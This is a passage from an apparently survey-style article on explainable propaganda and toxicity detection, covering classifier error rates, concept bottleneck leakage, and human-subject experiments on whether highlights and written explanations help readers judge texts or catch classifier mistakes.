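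The classifier left only 36.6% of the clean sentences unflagged. The published precision and recall for each class imply that it assigned a technique to about 2,830 sentences and matched the annotators' technique in about 230 of them, or one in twelve. For example, it labelled about 385 sentences as doubt, and 23 of those labels were right. These figures slightly understate its accuracy, because only one technique was kept per sentence and a label that matches a sentence's second technique counts as wrong.

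A wrong technique label makes an explanation misleading even if every feature value in it is correct. "How long will these cowards ignore our children?" is name calling, but direct questions are associated with doubt, so the classifier might label the sentence as doubt and explain that it is phrased as a question. The reader sees that it is a question and accepts the explanation without noticing that the problem is the word "cowards". The same cue would also support flagging an ordinary question, such as "How much will the new school cost?" A reader who sees this often enough may stop trusting the labels or come to think that questions are propaganda.

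Da San Martino and colleagues suggest that a future scoring method could treat confusing loaded language with name calling as less serious than confusing it with reductio ad Hitlerum, which means discrediting an idea by linking it to a hated group. This makes sense for explanations, because a reader mistakenly told that "cowards" is loaded language rather than name calling still learns where the problem is.

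Tools from 2026 have the same difficulty. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences and shows the technique when the user hovers over one. Across 23 techniques and nine languages, its classifier has a macro-F1 of 23.7, which counts every technique equally, and a micro-F1 of 41.8, which pools all decisions and so depends mostly on common techniques. Users can hide low-confidence labels with a slider, which is sensible if wrong labels get lower confidence scores. Another option is to offer fewer labels, as in *When Agents Persuade* (2026), which uses the PTC corpus to train a sentence classifier for only six techniques.

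### Detection in 2026

Kmainasi and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.735 on English sentences for their best system, a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on Arabic and English. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given no training examples, scored 0.657 and 0.673, and flipping a coin scores 0.470. *When Agents Persuade* cites three studies from 2024 that also found that language models did much worse than fine-tuned classifiers. Language models have improved since those studies, and some newer than GPT-5 are now available, so this gap may not last.

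The Multi-Granularity Network's 2019 results convert to a macro-F1 of 0.743 on the PTC corpus. The older network isn't necessarily better, because the articles, the list of techniques and the annotators are all different. But the two numbers don't show that sentence detection has become much more accurate in seven years. Naming techniques in spans hasn't clearly improved either. The best English score of Kmainasi and colleagues is 0.255, and the Multi-Granularity Network scored 0.226 on a similar measure on the PTC corpus.

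Training a model to explain its decisions in these ways didn't make it a worse detector. The Multi-Granularity Network learned to mark spans as well as flag sentences, and its sentence F1 was 3.2 points higher than plain BERT's. Kmainasi and colleagues trained one model on labels, techniques, spans and explanations, and another only to answer yes or no. The first scored 0.735 to the second's 0.711 on the new test set, and 0.685 to 0.593 on an older one. The first was also trained on Arabic examples, so some of the gain may come from the additional language.

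Putting the reasoning before the flag, as ReCoT does, has had mixed effects. Afroz and colleagues measure how much the predicted and annotated spans overlap, and average the scores over techniques:

| Method | Indian news articles | PTC corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, instructions only | 0.263 | 0.187 |
| Mistral with ReCoT (three examples) | 0.364 | 0.155 |
| Qwen with ReCoT (four examples) | 0.326 | 0.200 |
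| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.412 | 0.235 |

Mistral did much better with ReCoT than with plain instructions on the Indian articles, where fine-tuning was better still, but ReCoT made it worse on the PTC corpus. Afroz and colleagues attribute this to the example articles in the prompt. The Indian collection covers two political controversies, so a random example usually concerns the same events as the article being classified. In the PTC corpus, an article about the American military might come with examples about Iran and an outbreak of plague.

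Afroz and colleagues emphasise that ReCoT reaches 85% of the fine-tuned score on the PTC corpus. That figure compares the best ReCoT result, from Qwen, with a fine-tuned Mistral. They also scored the Mistral systems with the older measure of Da San Martino and colleagues, on which Mistral with one example in its prompt got 0.159, the fine-tuned version 0.127 and ReCoT at most 0.120. Whether reasoning reduces accuracy by 15% therefore depends on the measure, the model and the collection of articles.

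### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concept scores between a neural network and its final linear layer. It is meant to give the final layer named inputs while keeping the network's accuracy.

In the simplest version for text, a language model such as GPT-4 does the scoring. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to hate speech: a language model rates how well each adjective on a list describes a post, and a small classifier uses the ratings to classify the post and reports the most relevant adjectives. This gets expensive with many concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* calculates that labelling one encyclopedia dataset this way would take 266,560,000 requests, one for each pairing of 560,000 texts with 476 concepts.

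Its own method works in five steps, given here as they would apply to propaganda.

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, for example "insults an opponent" for propaganda and "cites a named source" for ordinary reporting.
2. A model of the same kind as Sentence-BERT scores each training text x on each concept c by the dot product of their vectors, E(c)·E(x). This took about 1.6 hours for the largest datasets.
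3. The program corrects the scores with the class label, setting a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to another class.
4. Training adds a layer to a network such as RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and adjusts both until the layer's outputs resemble the corrected scores.
5. The program sets negative outputs to zero and trains the linear layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero so that explanations stay short.

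The table shows the accuracy on four standard tasks, none of which involves propaganda.

| Task | Bottleneck, no correction | Bottleneck, with correction | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With the correction, the bottleneck is within 0.6 points of the unrestricted network on all four tasks and slightly ahead on two. Without it, the bottleneck is 4.5 to 5 points behind on three of them. So naming the cues loses almost no accuracy, but only with a correction that uses the answer to change what the names mean.

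Suppose a news report quotes a politician's insult, and the annotators consider the sentence clean. The sentence contains an insult, so "insults an opponent" should get a high score, but the correction sets it to zero because the concept belongs to the propaganda class. After enough such examples, the layer learns to score insults high in propaganda and low in quotations. Much of the decision is then made before the scores reach the linear layer. An editor who sees a score of 0 for "insults an opponent" beside a sentence containing an insult will rightly think something is wrong.

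The researchers asked crowd workers to rate whether the texts with the highest score for a concept match its name, and to choose between two models' explanations. Neither task would reveal the problem. Propaganda sentences with insults would rank highest for "insults an opponent" and fit the name well, and the sentence whose zero score puzzled the editor would be nowhere near the top.

### Information hidden in the concept scores

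*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as the concept layer passing on information about the target that the concept labels don't contain. The correction step makes leakage more likely, but it can also happen without that step, because each score is a number with many decimal places and the linear layer can combine hundreds of them.

A small example shows how far this can go. Let a network summarise a sentence in two numbers, e₁ and e₂, where e₁ measures how insulting the sentence is and is all the classifier needs. Replace them with scores for two absurd concepts:

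banana = e₁ + e₂

carpet = e₁ − e₂

A linear layer with a weight of ½ on each score gets

½ banana + ½ carpet = e₁

The classifier loses nothing, and its explanation would be that the sentence resembles a banana and a carpet. In general, if C is the matrix that turns the summary e into concept scores and w holds the linear layer's weights, then

w · (C e) = (Cᵀ w) · e

so every set of weights on the concepts is also a set of weights on the unnamed numbers. With at least as many independent concepts as numbers in e, the linear layer can imitate any linear classifier on e, whatever the concepts are called. The systems above have between 208 and 476 concepts for a summary of 768 numbers, which is some restriction, but training can choose the combinations that matter most.

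Experiments with image classifiers suggest this happens in practice. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that bottlenecks trained on random words are still much more accurate than chance. Limiting how many concepts contribute to each decision reduces the leakage but doesn't remove it. The paper adds that the step from image to concept score remains a black box in every such model, so there is no systematic way to check that a concept matches its name.

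A person can also correct the scores by hand and see whether the decision changes. If the linear layer relies on what the concepts mean, replacing the model's guesses with the true values should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, this raised the accuracy of three kinds of model but sharply lowered that of a fourth, which had evidently been using its scores for something other than the concepts' meanings. *Chat-CBM* (2025) found that standard bottlenecks on one image dataset were very accurate, but that correcting their concepts was ineffective. An editor using such a system could change "insults an opponent" from yes to no and still see the sentence flagged.

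Researchers have begun to measure leakage for text. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes news topics and encyclopedia entries among its datasets and reports both leakage and accuracy. It also describes an earlier method that adds a side connection to the network during training to absorb useful information that the concepts don't capture, so that training is less likely to push this information into the concept scores.

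A developer building a concept bottleneck to detect propaganda could train it twice, once with real concepts and once with random words in their place. If the version with random words has nearly the same F1, the names explain very little, even if they look sensible beside a flagged sentence. Yes/no concepts could carry less hidden information than decimal scores, but they might lose some of the accuracy that the bottleneck was meant to preserve.

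## Do the explanations help people?

An explanation can describe the classifier accurately, without lowering its F1, and still be useless to the person who reads it. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and the experimenters have to decide what it should help with. An editor may want to judge a sentence correctly, or to overrule the classifier's wrong flags and keep its right ones. A developer may want to understand the classifier well enough to predict what it will do with the next article.

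An explanation can improve people's judgements without helping them catch any of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose an editor working alone is right about 60 of 100 sentences, and the classifier is right about 85. An explanation that persuades the editor to copy every output raises the editor's score to 85, but the editor repeats all 15 of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier were right about only 40, the same explanation would lower the editor's score to 40. So persuasion looks like help whenever the classifier is more accurate than the people in the experiment.

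### Judging the text

Classifiers are much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and fake ones written by crowd workers. A linear SVM, which gives each word one fixed weight, classified 86.3% of new reviews correctly. People got about 60% right, even after a short training session.

In one of their experiments, 480 people completed such training and then judged 20 reviews each, with one of six levels of help. Some groups saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in each review. One of these groups saw the words in shades of blue, which showed how much each word counted but not in which direction. Another saw them in red if they pointed to a fake review and in green if they pointed to a genuine one.

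The blue highlights made no significant difference. The red and green ones raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the classifier's output, a statement of its accuracy, and written guidelines brought no significant further gain. Attention weights are never negative, so an ordinary attention heatmap resembles the blue display.

Part of the gain from the colours may come from persuasion. A linear SVM adds up word weights, so it probably calls a review full of dark red words fake, and participants could work out its answer without learning anything about fakes. But they didn't follow it very closely, since their 70% accuracy was 16 points below the classifier's.

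Lai and colleagues also had 16 students think aloud while judging reviews. All 12 who had seen examples with highlighted words were confused about why those words mattered, and several memorised them. One said, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Others made up reasons why the words mattered. Qu and colleagues describe an experiment by Schuff and colleagues in which people also made up reasons for words that the researchers had highlighted at random.

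People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it works. In another experiment by Lai and colleagues, 90% of the people who got both guidelines and selected examples called this training useful, but their accuracy afterwards was not significantly better than that of people without training.

Results on fake reviews may not carry over to propaganda. A review is fake if its writer never stayed at the hotel, whatever readers think, so a classifier can find patterns that people don't know about. Propaganda labels are human judgments, which the classifier learns to imitate. Lai and colleagues expect people to need little help with this second kind of task, but add that novices can discover something new from a model that imitates experts. This may apply to propaganda, since the PTC corpus team turned to professionals after finding that the average person overlooks propaganda they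 agree with.

Toxic posts are closer to propaganda, because the difficulty often lies in what a text implies. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, asked 454 people to act as moderators for 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were toxic posts that a classifier had missed, and ten were harmless posts that it had wrongly flagged as toxic. Each person got no help, only the name of the group that the post might target, an explanation written by the researchers, or one written by GPT-3.5. For a toxic post, the explanation named the targeted group and the implied stereotype. For a harmless one, it gave the reason the post only looked toxic, for example "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

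The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the hard toxic posts and 7.7 points on the hard harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the hard toxic posts. The researchers knew the right answers when they wrote theirs, so the larger gains show what a nearly perfect explainer could achieve.

The median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds without help to about 15 seconds with an explanation. Showing only the name of the targeted group, a word or two, added about four seconds without making people more accurate. In that condition, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. A propaganda tool that shows only "name calling" next to a sentence may have the same drawback, because the reader still has to work out what the label refers to.

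Written reasons also did well in a test on news. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, recruited 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists to judge eight news items, first alone and then with a truthfulness rating from an AI system. There was no real system. The researchers had set the ratings in advance, so that they were right for six of the eight items. Each participant saw one of three versions:

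- the rating alone
- the rating with a readability score and hand-made highlights, in one colour for claims worth checking and in another for emotional language
- the rating with a short written reason based on professional fact-checks

Across all three versions, the crowd workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the simulated system's 75%. The journalists' accuracy went from 88% to 89%. With the written reasons, the crowd workers' accuracy was no longer significantly different from the journalists', but with the highlights it was significantly lower. Each version had only eight to ten journalists, too few to show that the two groups were equally good. The written reasons could also contain facts from outside the article, which a classifier that reads only the article could not supply.

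*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly reports the same experiment. Both papers give 600 recruits, 167 exclusions and identical test statistics, so their results should be counted only once. *Beyond Transparency* adds answers to open questions. Of the participants who saw only the rating, 20.3% asked for more detail on how the system had reached it, compared with 10.0% of those with highlights and 8.3% of those with written reasons. When asked how they usually judge an article, about 69% mentioned the reputation of the source. Classifiers trained on outlet labels learn something similar, but their highlights may not reveal this, whereas people know when they are going by the outlet's name.

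### Catching the classifier's mistakes

On the PTC corpus, BERT's precision is 63%, so the annotators consider more than a third of the sentences it flags clean. Editors therefore need explanations that help them recognize wrong flags. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested whether explanations do this in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. "Feature-based" in their title refers to highlighted words, each of which is an input feature of the classifier. Participants did not see named cues such as sentiment.

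The texts were 96 comments from Wikipedia discussions. 108 people rated them, and the share who found a comment toxic became its true score. Another 480 people then guessed whether that share was below 25%, between 25% and 50%, between 50% and 75%, or higher. Each judged 48 comments and earned a five-cent bonus per correct guess. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Carton and colleagues deliberately picked many comments that the classifier got wrong. It chose the correct range for only 37.5% of them, so copying its answers would have hurt people's scores. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the classifier was "not entirely reliable". An explanation could raise accuracy in this experiment only by helping people tell the classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

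The highlights came from the hard-attention model that Carton and colleagues built in 2018. The full version marked every passage that the model identified as toxic, and the partial version marked only the most indicative one. The keyword version marked words with high weights in a separate logistic regression on word counts. In the table, misses are toxic comments that people judged harmless, and false alarms are harmless comments that they judged toxic.

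| Help | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

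None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of five points, so a benefit of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. But people with no help had the highest accuracy. Adding keyword highlights to a prediction lowered accuracy slightly, and adding other highlights changed it by 0.1 points or less.

People who couldn't see the classifier's predictions gave the same answer as the classifier 43.2% of the time, compared with 53.5% for people who could. Seeing the predictions raised accuracy where the classifier was right and lowered it where it was wrong. The full highlights left agreement almost unchanged, at 53.3%.

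The keywords came from a different model, so they could mark words that had nothing to do with the prediction next to them. The full highlights were faithful by design, in the sense that the predictor saw only those words. Yet people did about equally well with both. Carton and colleagues conclude that a simple dictionary can work as well as a sophisticated method, as long as it catches most of the relevant words. They caution that the classifier considered about half the comments harmless and highlighted little or nothing in them, which left less room for the versions to differ.

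Highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. When people saw no prediction, full highlights raised misses from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered false alarms from 17.9% to 13.3%, both significant changes. If 24 of the 48 comments were toxic, people missed about two more of them and wrongly flagged about one fewer harmless comment. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the highlighted words and pay less attention to the rest. People who saw highlights also questioned predictions of "toxic" more and predictions of "harmless" less. Seeing no highlighted words seems to reassure readers, even when the classifier has missed something.

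The same thing could easily happen with propaganda. If a display marks "stupid and petty" in one sentence and leaves the next unmarked, an editor may skim the unmarked sentence, even if it misrepresents an opponent's argument. Classifiers are also more likely to miss this technique, the straw man, than any other.

The one clear benefit was speed. Seeing a prediction without highlights added 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because people had to compare it with their own opinion. Adding the full highlights saved 1.9 seconds, or about 32 minutes per 1,000 comments. But people with both were only 0.2 seconds faster than people with no help, and they made more misses.

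Carton and colleagues argue that people and classifiers can gain the most from each other when they are about equally accurate and make mistakes on different texts. The news experiment by Schmitt and colleagues fits this description. Crowd workers alone were right 73% of the time, the simulated system 75%, and the two together 82%. Participants also committed to a judgement before they saw the system's rating, which Carton and colleagues had suggested as a way to reduce bias towards the classifier. Judging first would use up most of the time that highlights save.

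Written reasons can mislead people more than highlights because they present an argument. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's explanations were right for 25 of the 30 posts but for only six of the ten hard toxic ones. On those ten, people who read GPT-3.5's explanations were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for people who read the researchers' explanations. The gains quoted above imply a gap of 4.8 points instead of 7.7, so the two results probably use different scoring. GPT-3.5's explanation for one toxic post described it as harmless. Of the people who read that explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

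In the same experiment, an explanation helped with another post, which implied a stereotype about transgender people. Without help, 60.3% of participants failed to flag it, and GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy by 20.5 points. A written explanation seems to shift judgments on a hard case by 15 to 20 points toward its conclusion, so its value depends on how often that conclusion is right.

Schmitt and colleagues tested over-reliance with two of their eight items, a true story that the system rated as fake and a fake one that it rated as true. Crowd workers and journalists both agreed with these wrong ratings less often than with correct ones, so neither group followed the system blindly, but the crowd workers followed the wrong ratings more often than the journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues write that the written reasons, which brought the best results overall, also led to over-reliance,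 especially among crowd workers.

The evidence comes from only two items, and the errors were easier to notice than usual because Schmitt and colleagues chose clearly true and clearly fake stories. More worryingly, crowd workers trusted the system significantly more when it gave highlights or written reasons than when it gave only a rating, although its ratings, including the two errors, were the same in all three versions.

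### Understanding the classifier

Researchers usually measure understanding by simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the classifier's output on new texts. The results have been mostly negative. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) summarises several earlier experiments. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, and none clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict the output of linear models that estimate property prices when the models used two features, but not when they used eight.

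The second finding is a problem for feature-based classifiers, since Yu and colleagues' classifier has 44 features. A short list of the features that contributed most explains why the classifier flagged one sentence, but would not let a reader predict whether it will flag another.

Arora and colleagues suspected that predicting the classifier's output is too hard a test after a few examples. Someone may know that a certain word pushes the classifier towards "fake" without being able to weigh it against everything else in the review. So they added an editing task. Participants first guessed whether the classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then had three minutes to rewrite it to make the classifier less confident. They could watch its confidence change as they typed. The review still had to describe the same stay, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", for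 example, but could not add a complaint about the staff.

This tests understanding because a person who knows what the classifier responds to can change its output on purpose. It also resembles how an editor rewrites a flagged sentence. But a propagandist could use the same knowledge to avoid detection without changing the message.

The 173 participants were split into seven groups of about 25. Each person practised on 20 reviews and was tested on ten others, with one test review after every two practice reviews. Highlights appeared only during practice, so the test measured what people had learned. Attention weights were not among the explanations. One classifier was a logistic regression on single words (87.8% accurate), and the other was BERT (89.8%). The table shows how often people correctly guessed the classifier's output on the test reviews and how their edits affected it.

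| Classifier | Help during practice | Correct guesses | Average fall in confidence | Outputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
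| BERT | Word weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT | The same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses, which were not much better than a coin toss. This was true even for the logistic regression, whose weights exactly describe how it works. A model can be readable in Rudin's sense and still be hard to predict, because few people can keep hundreds of small word weights in mind.

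The editing task did show a difference between the explanations. People who had practised with the logistic regression's own weights lowered its confidence by three points more than people who had practised without them. The reliability of this difference is unclear because Arora and colleagues call it significant at the 0.05 level in their text but mark it only at the 0.1 level in their table of results, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0 points.

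LIME's explanations of BERT did not help participants. Participants made 67% of their first word substitutions on the 20% of words that LIME highlighted most, but these edits had little effect. Integrated gradients helped during practice, while the highlights were visible, but not in the test.

The most useful explanation came from a second model. Arora and colleagues used BERT to label about 13,700 more hotel reviews and trained a linear classifier to reproduce those labels. They then gave participants the 20 words with the largest weights for each of the two classes, along with highlights based on the classifier's weights. These participants lowered BERT's confidence by about 14 points more than the group without explanations (confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). The highlights without the word list had a smaller effect, and their advantage in the test could be due to chance.

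This is likely because highlights explain one review at a time, so people have to work out the general pattern themselves, while a list of cue words shows it to them directly. A developer could give the same kind of list for a propaganda classifier. A linear feature-based classifier doesn't need to be imitated to get this list, because its weights already provide it. Named cues such as "direct question" may also be easier to remember than single words, but Arora and colleagues tested only words.

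This result complicates Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another. The linear copy gave the same answer as BERT on 88.2% of the reviews, so it would wrongly explain at least one decision in nine, but it was still the best way to teach people what BERT generally responds to. A copy therefore seems acceptable for a developer who wants an overview, but risky for an editor who has to decide about one flagged sentence.

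Some evidence favours attention. Arora and colleagues mention that Treviso and Martins found people could predict a classifier's output from attention-based explanations alone. In such a test, though, the explanation can reveal the output. Someone who sees only "horrible" and "rude" will guess that the classifier called the review negative, but may know nothing about how it would treat another review. Arora and colleagues removed the highlights from the test phase for this reason.

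### Readers of propaganda

Most of these experiments deal with fake reviews, toxic posts or false news, but a few concern propaganda. *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical* (Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes ClarifAI, a tool that uses language models to detect propaganda in news articles and explain it in prose, with the aim of making readers slow down and think. In an online experiment, the tool encouraged more critical reading, and Zavolokina and colleagues stress the value of the explanations for this.

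Four of ClarifAI's five designers then helped to test whether the benefit lasts. Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, describe a browser extension in which GPT-4o marks 14 techniques in an article. They divided 506 people into five groups:

| Group | Help | First article | Second article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | Read without help |
| 2 | List of the 14 techniques with examples | – | Read after the list |
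| 3 | Marked techniques and explanations | Read with the tool | Read without the tool |
| 4 | Marked techniques and background facts | Read with the tool | Read without the tool |
| 5 | Marked techniques, explanations and background facts | Read with the tool | Read without the tool |

After each article, participants answered questions about their thinking, such as how much effort it had taken. While using the tool, groups 3, 4 and 5 reported significantly more critical thinking than group 1. On the second article, without the tool, their scores fell to the level of the other groups. A week later, 424 of the participants read a third article without help, and the groups again showed no consistent difference. Hoferer and colleagues conclude that people had used the tool as a crutch.

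Nobody read the first article without the tool, so differences between the articles could also explain the scores. If the first article prompted more critical reading than the second, the scores would have followed the same pattern even if the tool had no effect. The tool probably had some effect, because the two articles were similar in length and difficulty and the earlier ClarifAI experiment also found a benefit, but how much of the rise and fall it caused is uncertain.

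The experiment also does not show that the explanations caused the benefit. Group 4 got marked passages and background facts without explanations, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of the two groups with explanations. The marks alone may have been enough to make people read more carefully.

Participants with the tool reported thinking more critically and feeling more aware of propaganda, but the groups did not differ significantly in identifying propagandistic statements. These participants thus overestimated their progress, much like the people who called their training on hotel reviews useful.

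Help can also leave people worse off once it is gone. Maes (2025) of the MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people judged news items, discussed them with an AI system that presented evidence and argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. Performance improved by 21% with the system's help, but people's unaided ability to recognise false news fell by 15.3% over time. The size of the effect may be different for highlights beside a sentence, since this experiment used persuasive conversation. Still, the result suggests that a tool should be judged by how readers do both with it and later without it.

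Teaching may work better than labelling articles as people read them. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Persuasion Techniques in Online Propaganda*, showed people manipulative passages with annotations and guidance on how to analyse them. This improved their ability to recognise propaganda and name the techniques, though more for some techniques than for others. Telling people that the annotations came from experts rather than AI made no difference. Hoferer and colleagues' second group read definitions and examples of the techniques without any lasting benefit, so guidance on how to analyse passages may matter more.

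Xiao and colleagues also found that people judge such texts partly by their own ideology, as well as by the content and what they take to be the author's intention. This supports the worry about confirmation bias that led Yu and colleagues to propose named features. It doesn't show that named features would solve the problem, since a reader who agrees with an article can dismiss "much more negative than most sentences" as easily as a flag with no explanation.

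### Named features against attention highlights

No published experiment seems to have shown two groups of readers the same propaganda sentences, one with named features and the other with attention highlights. The closest is a third experiment by Lai and colleagues, on hotel reviews. It compared highlights based on the linear SVM's word weights with two kinds of highlights for BERT, which classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly. One kind came from LIME, and the other came from attention, by simply averaging the classification token's weights over the 12 heads of the last layer.

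People did better with training and explanations from the linear SVM than with those from BERT, although BERT was the more accurate classifier. Among the explanations for BERT, LIME worked better than attention. Both results count against attention heatmaps, but the second is confounded because LIME's highlights used two colours to distinguish words that pointed to a fake review from words that pointed to a genuine one, while the attention highlights used only one colour. The comparison of blue with red and green highlights had already shown that this direction matters even when the words are identical. Attention multiplied by its gradient also has a direction, and might have done better.

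The first result is better evidence for simple models than for named features, because the SVM's features were single words such as "Chicago", and a highlight on "Chicago" is as puzzling to a reader as an attention heatmap.

Schmitt and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mohseni and colleagues in which people used a news review platform with attention highlights. The explanations helped people understand the system more accurately and adjust their trust to its limits, but did not improve their performance on the task. This resembles the other findings on highlights.

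In a direct comparison on propaganda, the named features and the attention weights would usually come from different classifiers. If each group of readers saw the output of a different classifier, the group with the more accurate one would probably do better regardless of the explanations. The experimenters could avoid this by using only sentences from the PTC corpus that both classifiers label the same way, including a fixed share that both get wrong. A third group would see the flags without explanations, and a fourth would see only the sentences. With 80 people in each group, as in Carton and colleagues' experiment, the study should be able to detect a difference of about five points in accuracy. The experimenters should also ask participants whether they agree with each article's politics, because an explanation that helps only readers who already disagree with the article would do little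 against propaganda.
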